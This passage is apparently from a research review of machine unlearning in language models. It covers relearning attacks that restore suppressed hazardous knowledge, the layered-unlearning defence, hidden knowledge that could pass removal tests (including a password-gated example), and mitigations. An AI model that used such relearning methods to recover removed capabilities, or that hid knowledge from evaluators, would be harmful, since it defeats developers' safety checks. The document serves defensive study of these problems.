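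Text may also teach the model new things, since a passage for one fold can mention a fact that another fold asks about. The results on Years fit this explanation, because a sentence about one event does not give the date of another, and text had only a small advantage there. In one case text did worse than questions, when relearning B in the L-RMU model brought A to 0.33 with text and 0.40 with questions. Some of the recovery on WMDP and MMLU may therefore be new learning, though this would affect the layered and unlayered models alike.

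In the four-fold WMDP experiment, relearning from text removed most of the benefit of layering. When the attacker had text for B, C and D, accuracy on A reached 0.55 with RMU and 0.51 with L-RMU, a difference within the margin of error. When the attacker had questions instead, accuracy on A reached 0.47 with RMU and 0.31 with L-RMU.

These text results still support the inhibitor account's prediction that recovery depends on the earliest fold the attacker holds. In the L-RMU model, accuracy on A reached 0.33 after relearning D alone, 0.45 after relearning C, and 0.47 after relearning both. Whenever the attacker held B, accuracy on A was between 0.51 and 0.53. In the ordinary RMU model, recovery depended instead on how many folds the attacker held. Accuracy on A was 0.47 to 0.49 after relearning one fold and 0.53 to 0.56 after two or three.

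The gradual rise does not quite fit the account. If one surviving inhibitor were enough to suppress A, A should have stayed forgotten after the model relearned B, because relearning B leaves the first inhibitor in place. Each surviving inhibitor seems to add some resistance, and text relearning can apparently overcome a single one.

### Attackers outside the tests

All these results come from one model and one attack setting, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and four examples at a time. Qian and colleagues point out that this setting was enough to break RMU and SimNPO, but a different one might work better against a layered model. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, from 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and kept the most successful. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wider search over learning rates and numbers of passes, they recovered as much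 accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tries seven kinds of relearning attack at different learning rates and reports the strongest against each method.

How much a model relearns also depends on the data used to fine-tune it. On TOFU, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model could seem robust when the attacker fine-tuned it on retain data, but recover most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had some forget data.

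LU has not been tested against an attacker who has a few items from every fold. Each of Qian and colleagues' tests left at least one whole fold out of the relearning data. A real attacker would not know how the developer had divided the material. If the developer split it at random into three equal folds, ten randomly collected questions would have a 98% chance of including at least one from fold A.

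Qian and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their hypothesis implies that relearning items from A should weaken every inhibitor, because they all cover A, and bring back most of the forget set. This is an inference, not an experimental result, and nobody knows how many items from A an attacker would need. LU has not yet been tested with the usual form of Deeb and Roger's test, which splits the facts at random without regard to the developer's folds. Dividing the folds by subject would help only if the attacker's material came from the later subjects.

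No other group appears to have published a replication of LU or a comparison with it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* runs Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP and Years and compares methods including RMU and NPO, but not LU. The LU work was also Timothy Qian's master's thesis at MIT, issued in May 2025, and Qian's *Resume* lists it as a preprint.

### Hidden in separate places

The results on Years show that LU hides at least some knowledge without removing it. After question relearning on C, the L-RMU model scored 0.29 on A. It scored 0.40 after relearning B, and 0.43 after relearning B and C together. The dates in B and C could not have taught the model the dates in A, so the weights must still have held some of the dates in A, which a developer who tried only fold C would have missed.

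Deeb and Roger had acknowledged this gap in their own test, which may miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about their test, describes an extreme case in which a model recalls dangerous information only when the prompt contains a password. If fine-tuning could not remove the need for the password, the test would wrongly indicate that the information was gone.

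For their stress test, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers, leaving the stored facts untouched, and used gradient difference on the second half to make the model forget some of the birthdays. Because the retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, the model had to suppress the targeted birthdays individually and could not just stop answering questions about birthdays.

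Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the retained ones was 82%. Reaching this point took many attempts, but retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

Hiding facts one person at a time was therefore not enough to defeat the test. But the training only forced the model to distinguish forgotten birthdays from retained ones, not from one another, so one shared mechanism could still have hidden them all. LU also forces the model to distinguish between parts of the data to be forgotten, because its first stage has to suppress A while B and C remain available. This difference may explain why retraining restored the hidden birthdays, while relearning C on Years left A forgotten.

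## Theory and measurements of why forgotten knowledge returns

A shared inhibitor is only one possible reason why relearning some facts restores others. Researchers studied this effect in small neural networks decades before large language models existed, and several groups have recently measured what unlearning and relearning change inside a network. A full explanation has to cover both the recovery after ordinary unlearning and L-RMU's one-way protection, in which relearning the last fold leaves the first mostly forgotten, but relearning the first restores the last.

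### Free-lunch learning

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski noticed that after a network's recall of some associations had deteriorated, retraining it on part of them also improved the rest. Harvey and Stone (1995) recount this in *Unicycling Helps Your French*. People can show the effect too. In one experiment, participants learned the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard and partly forgot them. Relearning some positions then improved their memory of the others. Stone and Jupp (2008) call this free-lunch learning in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, and note that some studies of people do not find it.

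Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, explains the effect using a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂. The network multiplies two input numbers by these weights and adds the results. An association pairs an input with a target output. The combinations of weights that give the right output for one association form a straight line on a graph of w₁ against w₂. The lines for two associations cross at the one point that satisfies both. Relearning a single association moves the weights to the nearest point on its line.

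Suppose association A has the input (0.6, 0.8), B has the input (0, 1), and both have the target 3. The weights (1, 3) satisfy both. If random drift moves the weights to (2, 5), the output for A becomes 5.2, an error of 2.2. Relearning B moves the weights to (2, 3), and the error on A falls to 0.6. A improves because the drift in the second weight caused all of B's error and most of A's.

After some drifts, relearning B increases the error on A. From (3, 2), it raises that error from 0.4 to 1.2. But averaged over every direction of drift, relearning B removes 64% of the squared error on A. This share is the squared cosine of the angle between the two lines, so it is zero only if the lines are perpendicular. In linear networks, the probability that relearning helps approaches 1 as the number of weights grows.

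Stone and Jupp proved that the average effect reverses if forgetting shrinks all the weights toward zero. Halving the original weights gives (0.5, 1.5) and an output of 1.5 for both associations. Relearning B improves the output for A, raising it by 1.2 to 2.7. But if the target for A had been −3, the original weights would have been (−9, 3), and halving them would have left the output for A at −1.5. Relearning B would again have raised it by 1.2, but away from the target. If the two targets are equally likely, relearning B raises the average squared error on A from 2.25 to 3.69. The errors on A and B no longer have a common cause, so correcting one does not tend to correct the other.

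This theory applies to unlearning only by analogy. Language models are not linear, and unlearning pushes the weights in whatever direction makes the forget set less likely, rather than moving them at random or shrinking them evenly. The analogy still shows that recovery can happen without an inhibitor, as long as forgetting changes weights that several facts share.

Random drift does not explain one-way protection, because the angle between two lines is the same whichever association the network relearns. Uneven suppression, which may have protected A in the classifier on the plane, would also produce one-way protection here. If unlearning lowers the output for A by 15 and the output for B by 5, relearning B raises the output for A by only 4, while relearning A raises the output for B by 12.

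### Recovery without forgotten data

Harvey and Stone found that even unrelated training can improve recall of forgotten associations. They taught a small network 100 associations, disturbed its weights at random, and trained it on five new associations. After one pass, recall of the original set had improved in 65% of 380 runs. This happens because, in a space with many dimensions, moving randomly displaced weights toward an unrelated goal usually also brings them closer to their original values. When they instead disturbed the weights by training on other associations, recall improved in 63% of runs after one pass, but in fewer than half after the fifth.

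Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained image classifiers and made them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier can often label a typical one correctly without having trained on it. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone then raised that accuracy to nearly 100%.

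As a control, Siddiqui and colleagues retrained a classifier from scratch without the forgotten pictures, which was feasible because these classifiers were small. The retrained classifier also scored about 50% on the forgotten pictures, and the same fine-tuning left its accuracy unchanged. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures therefore did not teach the missing labels, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about them. Recovery was somewhat weaker after fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kinds, so data from the original training seems to restore more of what was forgotten.

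The distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted which methods would resist relearning, and the most vulnerable methods had moved the weights only a little. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that move them further. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the classifier by training on retained pictures. Another adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. These two methods resisted relearning best but were also among those that lost the most accuracy on new pictures.

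The success of random noise is hard to reconcile with free-lunch learning, which predicts recovery after random drift. Relearning may remove only a fraction of the error, so that a large error remains if enough noise was added. The repair stage also trains on retained pictures, as the attack does, so any easy recovery may already have happened before the attack begins.

Distance could explain why a layered model resists relearning better overall, if the extra stages move its weights further, but it does not explain one-way protection, because a single distance for the whole model does not distinguish fold A from fold C.

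In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how the weights change during such a recovery. They trained two-layer networks to recognise when a logical formula is true. Each formula has several clauses, and a clause is true when a particular set of inputs is on. The researchers could read from the weights which neurons detect which clause.

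The researchers erased one clause from the network, then fine-tuned it only on the other clauses, which shared no inputs with the erased one. When they had erased the clause by gradient ascent, the network learned to detect it again in 46% of runs. When they had instead trained a copy of the network on the clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original's weights, the clause returned in 83% of runs. It never returned when they had trained a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only.

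In the networks that Kodama and colleagues erased directly, fine-tuning moved the weights almost entirely along the same line as erasure had. The measure does not show which way the weights moved along that line, but the return of the clause suggests that they moved back. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery is a directed reversal and that random drift explains it poorly. They do not yet know why training on unrelated clauses has this effect.

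### Directions that relearning easily reverses

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a possible reason, based on activations in Llama 3.1 8B. Activations on the text to be forgotten vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions of greatest variation, called dominant components, tend to carry features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar. Minor components carry more of what is specific to one text.

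Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. The paper derives an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a positive constant. The formula comes from treating the network as linear near its current weights. Each relearning step then removes a fixed fraction of the remaining change, proportional to the variance. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along a component with one hundredth of the variance.

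According to the formula, an attacker who kept training would eventually recover everything. The paper argues that this would not happen in practice, because the minor components differ between examples and their effects on the weights average out. Both arguments depend on the attacker's data varying along the same dominant components as the forgotten data, which is plausible for two parts of one forget set but less so for unrelated text.

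The proposed fix is minor-component unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the average direction and the leading components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The loss then depends mainly on the remaining components, so training is less likely to change the parts that relearning reverses quickly.

The best results come from combining MCU with two other techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of a model's neuron layers away from their original directions. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes dominant components from the weight updates, so it applies a similar idea at a different point in training. The table gives accuracy in percent under the RTT attack.

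| Method | WMDP-Cyber before RTT | WMDP-Cyber after RTT | Years after RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 30.9 |

The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP-Cyber and 68.4% on Years. The full combination kept accuracy close to guessing after an attack that almost completely undid RMU on WMDP-Cyber. The combination scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model. Unlike LU's protection, this result does not depend on which fold the attacker holds, because RTT splits the facts at random.

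MCU contributes only part of the improvement. Adding it to RMU alone lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy after the attack by less than one point. CIR lowered accuracy the most, and adding MCU to it lowered accuracy by another 5.6 points. A control supports the dominant-component explanation. When the researchers subtracted the same number of random or middle-ranking components instead, accuracy after the attack was about 37%, the same as with CIR alone.

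This account explains ordinary recovery well and suggests a reason for one-way protection. Folds chosen at random should have nearly the same dominant components, so changing these to forget A would also damage B and C. LU's first stage has to keep B and C, which may force it to change components particular to A. The last stage has no later fold to protect, so it can change the dominant components. Relearning C would quickly reverse the last stage's changes but leave much of the first stage's in place.

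If this is right, the shared inhibitor may be a change in dominant components, and the two accounts would describe the same thing at different levels. No published experiment has checked this. A direct test would measure which components change at each stage of LU.

### The form of a sentence

Texts may be alike in wording as much as in subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made models forget some of TOFU's fictional authors, then tested whether relearning restored the authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions.

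The questions with similar wording restored more than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the similarly worded questions brought back forgotten names. The questions about the same authors brought back none, even though they could contain the forgotten names.

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the name that follows it. Relearning the phrase for other authors therefore let the model produce the forgotten names again. Paraphrasing the forget questions in many ways before unlearning made unlearning suppress the names themselves. With this change, relearning restored no names after 50 unlearning steps.

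Shared wording may have contributed to Deeb and Roger's results, since their questions on unrelated facts had the same multiple-choice format. Shared wording alone does not explain LU's one-way protection, because random folds contain the same kinds of sentences. But stock phrases are an example of something one inhibitor could suppress across a whole forget set.

### Fast suppression, slow loss

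Forgetting also depends on how long training lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training.

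The two changes have different causes. A steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to η × t, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Random noise in the updates partly cancels out, so it moves the weight only in proportion to η × √t. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time a steady push needs to cover a given distance, but quadruple the time that noise needs. Across the three learning rates Luo and colleagues tried, the time until the models stopped using the rules fit the pattern for a steady push, and the time until they lost the underlying representations fit the pattern for noise.

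They found a similar separation in a model that they trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before the 100th step, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that step. Renewed training on French restored the language immediately if it began before the 100th step, but recovery was much weaker if it began later.

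Although these experiments used narrow fine-tuning, not unlearning methods, they suggest why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Developers stop training soon after the unwanted answers disappear, to limit damage to other abilities, but the underlying knowledge may take far longer to decay.

In LU, noise has longer to erode fold A than fold C, because training stops reinforcing A in the first stage and C only in the last. This could also help explain the order of protection, but the four-fold WMDP experiment suggests that erosion isn't the main cause. If it were, A should stay forgotten whatever the attacker relearns, yet relearning text on the other three folds restored A almost as well in the layered model as in the ordinary one. Even allowing for some new learning, this suggests that most of A was still there.

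### Unrelated data

Qian and colleagues do not test whether LU resists fine-tuning on data unrelated to the forget set. This gap matters because people routinely fine-tune open models for harmless purposes and could restore dangerous knowledge by accident. Yoon and colleagues found that meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as Harry Potter text did.

Such results are also a problem for the inhibitor hypothesis, under which training on data outside every fold should remove no inhibitors. Siddiqui and colleagues nevertheless found recovery after training on retained pictures. Either an inhibitor can weaken without training on what it suppresses, or something else causes the recovery.

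Related data is normally a much stronger attack than unrelated data, and LU makes related data less effective. Qian and colleagues' intuition is that LU would therefore shrink the difference between the two, perhaps until both are equally ineffective. But the difference could shrink while unrelated data remained as effective as before. Researchers could test whether LU also weakens unrelated data by fine-tuning RMU and L-RMU models on ordinary text or mathematics problems and testing every fold.

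### Layering in alignment training

Qian and colleagues also suggest using layers to separate behaviours in alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and avoid harm. They start from Betley and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. One possible explanation is that a single run of alignment training creates one inhibitor for many kinds of bad behaviour, so removing it for one kind removes it for all.

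They propose that a developer first train a model to be harmless but unhelpful, then train it to be helpful while keeping it harmless. If these stages behave like those of layered unlearning, undoing the second would leave the first intact, so a model that lost its helpfulness would still be harmless. Undoing the first would also undo the second, so an attacker who made the model harmful would also make it unhelpful, and therefore less useful for causing harm.

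Nobody appears to have tested this proposal. It assumes that a model's helpfulness depends on the second stage, but many of the abilities that make a model helpful come from pretraining. An attacker could also fine-tune the model on competent answers to harmful requests, which would train it to be harmful and helpful at the same time.
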